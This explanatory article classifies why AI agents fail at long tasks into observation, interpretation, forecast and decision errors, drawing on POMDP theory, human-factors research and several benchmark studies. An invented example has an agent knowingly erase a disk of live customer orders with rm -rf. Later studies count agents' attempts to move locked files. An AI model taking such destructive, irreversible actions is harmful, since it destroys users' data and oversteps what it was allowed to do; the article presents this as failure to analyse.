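# Why AI agents fail at long tasks: wrong observations, wrong interpretation or wrong forecasts

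## How an agent follows the state of a task, and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by acting on an environment, such as a computer's file system or a website, and adjusting to the results. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how text continues) chooses the actions. Some tasks take hundreds of steps, and a run can fail at any of them. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the step, component or kind of error that caused a run to fail. The agent may have received false or incomplete information, misinterpreted correct information, or expected the wrong result from its action. It may also have got all of this right and still chosen a bad action. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, a better tool for reading web pages won't help an agent that read the page correctly but drew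 the wrong conclusion.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that wraps around the model. The harness prepares the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of the work, repeating a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

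*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

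During a run, the model learns about the environment only through what the harness puts into the prompt, such as tool output, page text, a screenshot or a message. This material is the agent's observation. If a file changes after the agent has listed it, the prompt still contains the old listing.

In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole of the previous one, so a mistaken remark that the model wrote at step 12 is still part of its input at step 90. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them. The agent loses any detail missing from the shorter list unless it looks again. People who investigate a failure work mainly from the trajectory, which is the full record of a run's observations, written reasoning and actions in order.

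### A decision process with a hidden state

The standard mathematical description of this situation is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence, drawing on earlier work in operations research. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its turns sometimes overshoot and a T-junction sometimes looks to it like an L-junction, so it is never quite sure where on the map it is. The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its main elements are these:

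- The state, *s*, is the true condition of the environment at a given moment. In a task, it consists of the facts that determine which actions will succeed.
- An action, *a*, is anything the agent can do.
- The transition function, T(*s*, *a*, *s′*), gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- An observation, *o*, reaches the agent after an action. Its probability, O(*s′*, *a*, *o*), depends on the action and on the state the action led to.
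- The belief, *b*, assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to every state the environment might be in.
- The policy, π, chooses an action on the basis of the belief.

The last part of the definition is a reward function, which scores outcomes. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

After each action and observation the agent has to revise its belief. Probability theory fixes how:

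*b′*(*s′*) = O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum runs over all the states the environment might have been in before the last action. To update its belief, the agent starts from the old belief, works out where the last action would have led from each possible state, gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

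Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west works with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move off either end leaves the agent in place. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, it should give squares one, two and four probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though it has seen only identical squares, because it combined what it saw with what it knew about its own moves.

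Now suppose the agent wrongly assumed that its moves always worked. Applying the same rule to the same two observations, it would be certain that it was on square four. The agent needs the transition function both to predict what an action will do and to work out what state its past actions have left the environment in. One mistake about how the environment works can therefore lead to a wrong forecast, a wrong belief about the current state, or both, which will make some failures hard to classify.

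The model also does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking for directions takes time, and the robot may learn by driving forward that it is in a dead end. The agent therefore has to decide whether to look before acting, and it can decide badly by not looking even if it has an accurate sense of its own uncertainty.

Researchers who study language-model agents use almost the same notation. *PABU* (2026), which describes a method for more efficient agents, assumes that the agent has no direct access to the state and must estimate it from partial observations and past actions. However, ordinary language-model agents do not carry out the calculation above. The model receives the history as text and produces the next action, and whatever belief it has is implicit. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) made the belief explicit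 by splitting the agent into two models. The first writes short claims about the environment and labels each on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The second chooses the action from those claims, the goal and the latest observation, without the full history. In three kinds of text-based game, the version built on a small model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 72.8% of tasks on average, against 58.3% for the same model trained to output actions directly. With a somewhat larger model the gap was narrower, 79.3% against 74.0%. For failure attribution, the list of claims matters more than the scores, because an investigator can compare the claims with the true state. An ordinary agent leaves no such list, so its "belief" means what it takes the task state to be, in whatever form the model holds it.

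### Four kinds of failure

*Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of how language-model agents use the information they encode, lists three requirements for acting over many steps. The agent must maintain relevant information about the environment, anticipate how different actions affect what happens later, and use both to choose its next action. Maintaining information involves both taking it in and working out what it means, so there are four points at which an agent can go wrong.

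- Observation error: the agent fails to obtain, or wrongly registers, information about the state. The fault lies in *o*, or in how the agent takes it in.
- Interpretation error: the agent registered the information correctly but draws a wrong conclusion from it about the present state. The fault lies in the step from *o* to *b*.
- Forecast error: the belief about the present is right, but the agent expects the wrong consequences from an action. The fault lies in the agent's version of T.
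- Decision failure: belief and forecast are good enough, and the agent still picks a bad action. The fault lies in π.

Each definition assumes that the earlier stages went well. A garbled observation will usually make the belief and the forecast wrong too, but it counts as one observation error because the agent handled the later stages correctly given what it observed.

A bad result can occur without any of the four. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing because of network delay or a system error. An agent that expects exactly those odds has made no mistake when the command fails, but it may make one at the next step if it assumes the lights are off.

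### The origin in human factors

The first three kinds come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley published a model of situation awareness, which is what pilots and other operators need to know about a changing situation. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model's three levels. Perception is detecting the relevant elements of the environment and their condition, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what they will do next. For example, a pilot reads the altimeter, realises that the aircraft is too low for the terrain ahead, and foresees that it will reach the ridge in two minutes.

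Endsley also devised a way to measure the levels separately, in which the experimenter stops the task without warning, blanks the display and questions the operator about each level. Qu and colleagues used it with 30 people who shared a mock search-and-rescue task with a four-legged robot. Participants wearing augmented-reality glasses did better than those with a phone at perceiving the robot, but no better at comprehending or projecting what it was doing. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real gain at the two higher levels. Still, the result fits the idea that better perception does not automatically improve comprehension or projection.

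Endsley listed typical errors under each level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) used the levels to sort incident reports from hospitals, and its version of *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors* has ten entries. In this list, a "mental model" is a person's working knowledge of how a system behaves.

| Endsley's level | Errors listed under it | Counterpart in an agent |
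|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available; data hard to detect; failure to monitor or observe data; misperception of data; memory loss | Observation error |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model; use of an incorrect mental model; over-reliance on default values | Interpretation error |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model; over-projection of current trends | Forecast error |

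The match is close but imperfect. "Data not available" is hardly the operator's fault, and calling something an observation error likewise doesn't blame the agent, because the harness or the website may have caused it. Treating memory loss as a failure of perception makes sense for an agent when compaction has removed a fact from the prompt, but less sense when the fact is still there and the model fails to use it. The missing or incomplete mental model appears under two levels, for the same reason that the transition function has two uses in the POMDP. The list ends at projection, so it needs a fourth kind of failure, the decision failure, for someone who saw, understood and foresaw everything and then did the wrong thing.

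The name of Endsley's concept can cause confusion, because in AI safety "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides this self-knowledge into five levels. At the lowest, a system can identify itself as an AI. At higher levels it can tell an evaluation from real use, understand how its developers trained it, and reason about how its outputs will affect its own future. At the top it can predict its own behaviour. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for an accurate representation of the external environment and treats self-knowledge separately, and *AwarenessBench* (2026) cites Endsley for much the same sense. A model can have one kind of awareness without the other. For example, it may recognise that it is taking a test but lose track of which file it has just edited. "Knowledge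 of the task state" is the safer phrase for the ability to keep track of such things.

### One deleted folder, told four times

The four kinds can look almost the same on the surface, as an invented case shows. A company's server has a folder, `/srv/app/tmp`, with several thousand scratch files whose names all begin with "cache". It also has a subfolder called `orders`, where an administrator once attached the disk that holds the company's live customer orders. A user asks an agent to remove the temporary folder. The agent looks around and then runs `rm -rf /srv/app/tmp`, which erases a folder and everything beneath it without asking for confirmation. By default, this includes the files on any disk attached there, so the command erases the customer orders too.

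In the first version, the failure is an observation error. The agent lists the folder before deleting it, but the harness passes on only the first two hundred lines, in alphabetical order, and gives no sign that it has cut the rest. The line for `orders` is among those cut, so the agent reasonably concludes that the folder holds only scratch files.

In the second case, the agent receives the whole listing and a table of attached disks. It correctly notes that `orders` is a separate disk and that files on it changed within the last minute, but concludes that the disk is a leftover copy from an old migration. This is an interpretation error, because leftover copies do not change from minute to minute and the agent had already noted the recent changes.

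The third agent works out that the disk holds live orders. It expects the command to delete the scratch files and stop where the other disk begins, but it has not set the option that keeps the command to one disk. This is a forecast error, because the agent understood the state of the server but wrongly predicted what the command would do.

In the last version of the example, the agent knows that the orders are live and that the command will erase them. It could detach the disk first with one more command, but it notes that the user asked for the folder to be deleted, and deletes it. This is a decision failure. It would also be one if the agent had reasonably estimated a one-in-three chance that the data was live and deleted the folder without checking.

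The agent runs exactly the same command and does the same damage in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence. The tool output, if someone kept it, distinguishes the first case from the rest, though a complete listing in the record does not prove that the model registered every line. The agent's written reasoning would separate the other three if it faithfully reflected what led to the command. An investigator could also repeat the run with the missing fact supplied and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

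## Wrong observations

An agent can have a false picture of the task state before it has drawn any conclusions. People often say that such an agent "misperceived" its environment, but the word covers several different events. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, describe a shopping agent whose user asks it to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three unrelated items from earlier browsing, and the agent orders the whole cart without listing its contents first. The same wrong order could come about in other ways too:

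| What happened | In the shopping case | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The information was unavailable | The shop gives the agent no way to list the cart | Observation, caused by the shop's software |
| The agent never looked | It could have listed the cart but did not | Observation, or decision if the agent knew it was unsure |
| It looked and overlooked something | The list included the extra items, but the agent passed over them | Observation if the model never took them in, otherwise a later stage |
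| It misread something | It misread the extra items' names as names on the checklist | Observation, though hard to tell from misinterpretation |
| The tool reported falsely | The shop returned an outdated list without the extra items | Observation, caused by the shop's software |

Only a change to the shop's software or the harness can fix a missing or false report, but the agent may still make its own mistake in responding to it. If the agent put an item in the cart a minute ago and the cart list omits that item, the agent has reason to doubt the list, and trusting the list anyway is an interpretation error. If the agent knows that it cannot see the cart, it could ask the user before paying.

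A failure to look is harder to classify. An agent that suspects the cart holds something else but pays without listing the contents commits a decision failure, like the agent that deleted a folder it thought might hold live data. If the agent instead assumes the cart is empty, its choice makes sense given that belief, and the error is one of observation because it never checked. The unfounded certainty could also count as an interpretation error, since Endsley's list of human errors puts "over-reliance on default values" under comprehension. Choosing between these labels requires knowing how sure the agent was, and agents seldom write that down.

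### How often agents fail to look

Jiang and colleagues estimated how common such failures are by sampling 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks, AppWorld and ALFWorld. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday applications, such as email and shopping. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. All 60 runs used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in an ordinary agent loop.

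For AppWorld, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, as the judge. It read each run together with a report of the checks the run had failed, and picked the label that best answered the question "if you could only fix one root cause". There were seven labels:

- No read: the agent never requested the information it needed.
- Read but overlooked: it requested the information but ignored the field, filter or row that mattered.
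- Schema or value assumed: it relied on a detail it had never seen, such as a field called `card_id` when the real name was `payment_card_id`.
- Reasoning: it had observed everything it needed and went wrong in logic, matching, arithmetic or the construction of a loop.
- The remaining three labels cover misuse of an application's functions, misunderstanding of the instruction, and giving up or running out of steps.

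"No read" and "assumed" together accounted for 11 of the 30 runs (36.7%), and "read but overlooked" for 10 (33.3%). Jiang and colleagues count reasoning and the last three labels as "other", which covers the remaining 9. With only 30 runs, these shares are rough, and sampling error alone could put the true figure for the first group anywhere from about 22% to 55%.

The more dramatic ALFWorld figures come from a simple script, which counted 20 of 30 failures (66.7%) as overlooked information and 8 (26.7%) as information the agent never acquired. The script went through a list of questions and stopped at the first that applied. If the agent never saw the object it needed, or saw too few of them, the script counted the information as never acquired. It counted the information as overlooked if the agent saw the object but never picked it up, picked it up but never cleaned, heated or cooled it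 as required, or never put it in the right place.

That definition of overlooking is very broad. The script gives the same label to an agent that never noticed the potato and to one that noticed it, made a bad plan and ran out of steps before reaching it. It has no category for bad reasoning or decisions, and it doesn't use the agent's written reasoning. It labels cases where an object was seen but never picked up "inventory_blocked", which suggests instead that the agent's hands were already full. The 66.7% is better read as the share of failures in which the agent had seen the objects it needed and still did not finish.

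Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is failing to ground their actions in the environment, not poor reasoning. The AppWorld labels give this some support, at least for one small model and one judge. The ALFWorld labels can't support it, because the script could not detect reasoning errors.

Individual runs still help explain why agents fail to look. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from every application, deleted it from one and assumed that the others stored none. Others found the right note or document but, without opening it, wrote code for the format they expected. Agents seem more likely to overlook a relevant fact when it arrived many steps earlier or sits in a long response full of irrelevant fields.

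### Making the agent look first

*ACCORD* adds a second agent that intervenes before any action that would change the environment. In AppWorld, the second agent receives the proposed action and the trajectory so far. It picks out relevant facts from the trajectory, can make read-only calls to find missing ones, and then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the first agent sees the evidence, but not the second agent's opinion, and tries again. In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a report of the current state, such as where the first agent is and what it is carrying, instead of giving a verdict. The first agent then uses the report to choose its action again. The method also adds short instructions to the first agent's prompt, telling it to explore before acting and to inspect content instead of guessing.

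With GPT-5-mini, success rose from 63.7% to 78.0% on AppWorld's normal tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on its harder ones. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder tasks. On 109 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rose from 70.6% to 78.0%. Asking the model to criticise and refine its own proposed action, without new information, lowered success slightly in AppWorld and from 70.6% to 62.4% in ALFWorld. This fits the idea that the agent often lacked facts that more thinking could not supply.

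Most of the improvement on the harder AppWorld tasks came from the added instructions, which alone raised success from 42.0% to 60.4%. The second agent added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions raised success from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the second agent added another 6 points. An instruction to look gives the agent no facts about the task and no new tools. In the runs that succeeded only with the instruction, the agent could already have looked without it, so the fault was at least partly in how it chose its actions. "No read" therefore seems more like a decision failure than its name suggests.

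The timing of observations also mattered. On the normal tasks, an instruction to survey the environment at the start lowered success slightly when used alone, from 63.7% to 61.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of early facts as later steps accumulate, and that they can't anticipate at the start what a particular action will require.

The second agent can also catch other kinds of mistakes, so the gain is an imprecise measure of how many failures began with a wrong observation. In one worked example in its prompt, an agent is about to send $50 as one person's share of a $120 dinner for four. The user's request contained everything the agent needed, but the agent made an arithmetic error.

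### A grade B recorded as an A

An agent may look in the right place and still misread what is there. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in a reimbursement claim. At step 25 the agent sees a worksheet that shows grade B for one segment of the claim, but at step 26 it describes that segment as grade A. At step 75 it applies an allowance of 100% where the rules call for 80%, and at step 83 it enters an inflated amount.

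This could be an observation error or an interpretation error. The model may have misread the B in the image as an A, or it may have read the B correctly and then misinterpreted what the worksheet said about the segment. In either case, the trajectory contains an image with a B followed by a sentence with an A.

Zhao and colleagues label every failure with a stage, which is where in the agent's processing the error arose, and a mechanism, which is how it arose. The six stages are observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action and verification. Observation means acquiring or reading what is available, and representation means turning it into a description or association. The misread grade falls under representation because the error appears in the agent's description of the worksheet. Of the nine mechanisms, its label is "misinterpretation", which means getting the meaning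 or value of a recorded fact wrong.

The second label preserves distinctions that a single "perception" category would lose. If the agent had read the B correctly but assigned it to a different segment, the mechanism would be "wrong association". If it had described the grade correctly but later failed to notice that someone had changed it, the mechanism would be "stale state". If it had left the grade out, the mechanism would be "information omission". An investigator can regroup the cases later to separate observation from interpretation.

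The boundary between the first two stages, observation and representation, is still unclear. Reading a B as an A sounds like an observation error, because "reading" belongs to that stage, yet Zhao and colleagues classify it as a representation error. They offer three questions for settling borderline cases, such as whether a description was wrong when the agent formed it or became outdated afterwards, but none of the three separates observation from representation. In practice, the stage label records where the error first became visible, which may be later than where it began.

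Their collection contains 270 failed runs by agents that control a computer screen or a simulated robot. In 145 of them, annotators needed an image to verify the diagnosis. In the reimbursement claim, for example, the agent's text is consistent after step 26, with a grade of A, a full allowance and a matching amount. If nobody kept the screenshot and no other record gives the grade on the worksheet, an investigator cannot discover the misreading.

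AI models often get these diagnoses wrong, even with the images. GPT-5.6 Sol, working inside OpenAI's Codex harness, had the best overall score of the setups tested. It named the same stage as the human annotators in 53.0% of runs, the same mechanism in 33.3%, and both in 22.6%. On the 145 runs that depended on images, removing all the images lowered its accuracy on the mechanism from 36.6% to 29.0%.

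Zhao and colleagues also restarted the failed runs just before the original error and gave the agent the correct diagnosis. Across five models, only 32.8% of the image-dependent runs then succeeded. Adding the evidence behind the diagnosis, such as the image the first agent had misread, raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points. One agent was warned that it had been trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. It fetched the can from the right table but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

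### Perception errors in computer use

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, labelled failures on a larger scale, for agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. Of the 1,019 runs they collected, 579 failed. Human annotators tagged each failed run with one or more of four error types:

- Reasoning and planning: the agent perceives the environment correctly but forms a bad plan, lacks knowledge of the software, stops too early or repeats itself.
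- Action: the plan and the target are right, but the agent clicks in the wrong spot or presses the wrong key.
- Perception: the agent extracts, interprets or monitors visual information incorrectly. It may imagine a button, miss an error message or misread text.
- Memory: the agent fails to retain, recall or update something it learned earlier in the run.

Reasoning-and-planning errors appeared in 86% of the failed runs. The other three types could still appear in more than 14%, because one run can have several tags. An agent that misreads a menu at step 10 and starts repeating the same actions at step 40 may have both a perception and a planning error, and the tags do not show which one caused the failure.

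The 86% appears to contradict the AppWorld result, where missing or overlooked information explained 21 of 30 failures, partly because the two studies categorize failures differently. *ACCORD* classifies ordering a cart without first listing its contents as "no read". Sun and colleagues have no category for failing to look. They would most naturally count the same failure as bad planning, because their perception errors concern visual information that the agent handles wrongly. Their perception category is also broader than observation error in one respect, because it includes misinterpreting what is on the screen.

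These figures include almost no failures caused by the environment. Before annotation, Sun and colleagues discarded runs that a website had persistently blocked or that had frozen. Annotators could tag any remaining failure that the agent had not caused as "others", a category the researchers left out of the profile. These exclusions make sense for comparing agents, but they make the profile a poor measure of how often agents fail in real use because a tool gave them wrong information.

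Automated judges also miss perception errors easily. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on telling successful agent runs from failed ones. On a set of especially hard cases, the models had more trouble spotting failures that involved perception errors than failures of reasoning and planning. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%. An agent that misreads the screen will usually write an account that fits the misreading, so counts of perception errors that rely on such judges are likely too low.

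### One label per failure

Some researchers give each failure a single label to avoid overlapping tags, but they then need a rule for failures with several faults. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to analyse how models fail at spatial puzzles about connections, enclosures and knots. Its eight "reasoning" tasks ask a question about one or more pictures, such as which points in a maze a path connects. In its five "planning" tasks, the model acts step by step and sees a new picture after each move.

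The researchers sampled 35 failures per task from each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight InternVL3.5-241B. They then went through seven categories in a fixed order and gave each failure the first category that explained it:

1. The response is unusable, for example because it breaks off before an answer.
2. The model misunderstands the task or its rules.
3. It relies on a wrong visual fact (perception).
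4. It assumes an impossible move.
5. It predicts the wrong state after an action.
6. It misjudges whether a spatial relation survives a change.
7. It chooses a poor action although everything earlier is in order.

By this method, perception accounted for 47.5% of the 560 reasoning failures and 22.0% of the 350 planning failures. Poor choice of action accounted for 25.4% of the planning failures.

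The order in which the categories are checked affects these shares whenever a failure has more than one fault. Suppose that, out of 100 failures, 40 involve only a perception error, 30 only a poor choice of action, and 30 both. If perception is checked first, it accounts for 70 failures and action choice for 30. If action choice is checked first, perception accounts for 40 and action choice for 60. *MindTopo* checks action choice last, so the 25.4% assigned to that category includes only failures that no earlier category could explain.

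The rule can also hide perception errors, because any misreadings in unusable responses go uncounted. These responses, most of which broke off before giving an answer, made up 46.4% of InternVL's reasoning failures.

It makes sense to start with the earliest fault, because a model that misreads the board cannot be expected to choose well. But that fault is only a possible cause of the failure, and the model might have failed even without it.

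The planning figure also depends heavily on one type of puzzle, Pipe, in which the model rotates pieces of pipe until they all connect to a source. Pipe accounted for 63 of the 77 planning failures that Ge and colleagues attributed to perception. Without it, the share attributed to perception falls from 22.0% to 5.0%. Both models they analysed failed all 300 Pipe puzzles in the main test, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved 54.7% of them, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models.

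A separate experiment gives reason to doubt that perception was the only obstacle in Pipe. Ge and colleagues replaced the picture with a symbolic description of the same state, so the model didn't have to read an image. If misreading the picture were the only problem, success should have risen. InternVL solved one of 60 puzzles from pictures and none from descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of the Gemini model in the error analysis, solved none either way.

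Flash-Lite did improve on two puzzles where perception was not the most common error label. In Swap, which involves rearranging lettered blocks, its success rate rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, though most of the labelled failures were misunderstandings of the rules. In Chat Noir, where the player has to trap a moving cat, its success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.0%, and the most common label was poor choice of action. The comparison is loose because the error analysis did not include Flash-Lite's failures, and symbolic descriptions can also be hard to read.

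## Wrong interpretation of what was observed

An agent makes an interpretation error when it reads its tool output correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the current state. It can misinterpret a single observation, such as by mistaking a disk of live orders for a leftover copy. It can also go wrong when it has to combine observations from different times because no single one shows the current state.

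State tracking means working out the current state from a starting point and a series of changes. For example, if an agent learns that a warehouse holds 40 crates, then that 15 have left, and later that 10 have arrived, it has to compute the current total of 35 because no message states it. An agent that answers 25 has left out the last change, and one that answers 40 has left out both. But an outdated answer doesn't prove an interpretation error, because the agent may have missed the last message.

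### From boxes to agents

Researchers studied this ability as "entity tracking" before language-model agents existed. By 2022 they disagreed about how well language models could do it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) cites Schuster and Linzen's finding that even models the size of GPT-3 struggled with basic cases.

In 2023 Kim and Schuster published an influential test, the boxes task. In the version described in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), the model reads what seven boxes contain, then up to twelve operations that change the contents, and then states what is in each box. If no operation affects a box, the model can copy the opening description, so those boxes don't test tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "binding", or linking a thing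 to a fixed property, from updating the link when the property changes.

Models may do poorly on the boxes task partly because its format is artificial. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used natural stories instead, and a model with only 410 million parameters matched human readers, who were far from perfect. But theoretical work suggests a more lasting weakness. According to the overview in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can imitate step-by-step updating with shortcuts that tend to break on unfamiliar inputs.

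Newer benchmarks test whether agents keep up with facts that change over a long conversation or task. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) define "state drift" as a model acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact when the current version is in its prompt. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long chats, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt, and it got 36 wrong. Judge models from two families both classified 16 of those failures (44%) as drift, more than any other kind.

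That share is uncertain. With so few failures, sampling error alone allows a range from 30% to 60%, and human annotators assigned drift less often than the judges did. Agreement between two passes of the main judge was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but agreement with a judge from another family was only 0.37. The judges also could not agree on why the model had used the outdated value. In some cases it might have ignored a revision, and in others it might have used a value because it came up more often than the right one.

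Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, in which a program generates the events of each conversation and a language model then writes the dialogue. Replaying the events gives the correct answer, and replaying them with a deliberate mistake gives the answer a careless reader would reach. One such mistake is failing to update a derived figure, such as a budget that depends on headcount, when its inputs change. The scoring can then separate outdated answers from other wrong ones without relying on a judge's opinion about the cause.

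On this test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time, even with the whole conversation in its prompt. A method that kept a separate list of facts and marked which ones later events had replaced or thrown into doubt raised this to 36.3%. In both cases the model answered without writing out any reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. Fan and colleagues argue that drift is not caused by a lack of reasoning, because switching reasoning on for 50 of the earlier chat questions lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%. But that difference is only four answers and could easily be chance.

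Benchmarks set in a changing world can mix interpretation errors with observation errors. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks such as arranging a dinner for several people in a simulated city. Some tasks came in two versions, one in which the city stayed the same and one in which it changed during the task, for example when the chosen restaurant became unavailable. Compared with the matching unchanged tasks, success was 70.3% lower in one changing setting and 79.3% lower in another. The main new problem was that agents did not fetch updated information. That is usually an observation error, so the drop is little evidence of how well the agents interpret what they have seen.

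### The file-lock experiment

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small task that separates the two more cleanly. The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file from `/logs` to `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It has eight turns, with one command per turn.

The opening message shows which files are locked. After commands 2, 4 and 6, a background job picks a file at random and locks it if it is unlocked, or unlocks it if it is locked. A message names the file but does not give its new status. All messages and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information to work out which files are locked. The agent can also use a turn to run `stat`, which displays the status of one file.

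In one recorded run, `alpha.log` starts unlocked, while `beta.log`, `gamma.log` and the report start locked. No toggle affects `alpha.log` or the report.

| Command | What the agent sees | `beta.log` now | `gamma.log` now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `cd /logs` | It is now in `/logs` | Locked | Locked |
| 2. `ls` | The folder holds beta and gamma; a job has toggled gamma | Locked | Unlocked |
| 3. `stat gamma.log` | Gamma is unlocked | Locked | Unlocked |
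| 4. `mv gamma.log` | Gamma has moved; a job has toggled beta | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 5. `stat beta.log` | Beta is unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 6. `mv beta.log` | Beta has moved; a job has toggled beta | Locked | Unlocked |
| 7. `stat beta.log` | Beta is locked | Locked | Unlocked |
| 8. `done` | | Locked | Unlocked |

A file's current status is the last one the system displayed if the file has been toggled an even number of times since then, and the opposite if the number is odd. For example, `beta.log` starts locked, becomes unlocked after command 4 and is locked again after command 6. The agent in this run made no mistakes, but it spent three of its eight turns directly checking facts that it could have worked out from the history with a small calculation.

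The researchers tested two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have roughly 8 and 9 billion parameters. They ran each model with and without reasoning, meaning text that the model writes for itself before choosing a command. In the runs with reasoning, they also varied how much of the model's earlier text stayed in the prompt. An attempt to move or delete a locked file in `/logs` counted as a violation, even though the system blocks it. The violation rate is the share of all attempts to move or delete files in `/logs` that targeted locked files.

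| | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Reasoning, with only earlier commands kept | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning, with earlier replies kept too | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Reasoning, with all earlier reasoning kept | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Reasoning greatly reduced violations even when the harness deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so the benefit came mostly from working things out again at each step. Keeping earlier reasoning made little difference to violations in these short runs, though it helped Qwen3.5-9B complete more tasks. Keeping it mattered more in runs of sixteen turns with seven toggles, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

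Qwen3-8B used `stat` about three times per run without reasoning and about 1.5 times with it, so looking too rarely does not explain why the agents without reasoning failed.

### How many violations came from losing track

Most of the violations behind the 22.8% came from failing to use a lock status the model had already been shown, not from losing track of the locks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last status the system had displayed for the file was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the model could have taken the status from its prompt without computing anything.

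The model could also usually report such facts. At 400 points in saved runs, Mouseli and Moayedi asked it whether each file was locked and compared how strongly it favoured "locked" over "unlocked". Among files that had not been toggled since their status was last displayed, a locked file scored higher than an unlocked one in 99% of possible pairs. This suggests that many of the violations were closer to decision failures, although a model that can answer a question about a lock may not use that knowledge when it picks a command.

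The models made tracking errors when the same question was about a file that had been toggled an odd number of times since its status was last displayed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B ranked 28% of pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to give the outdated status. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 77%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 56%, close to guessing, with or without reasoning.

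Qwen3-8B's actions showed the same pattern. The researchers made pairs of histories that were identical except for the opening status of one log file, which a background job then toggled once. Without reasoning, the model tried to move the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was currently locked, but in only 4 when it was currently unlocked, so it was acting on the opening status. With reasoning, the counts were 4 and 37, so it mostly acted on the current status.

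For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered attempts to move a locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303 pairs, but correct moves hardly changed, going from 13 to 12. Fewer violations therefore don't always mean that a model understands the state better, since it may instead be acting less often.

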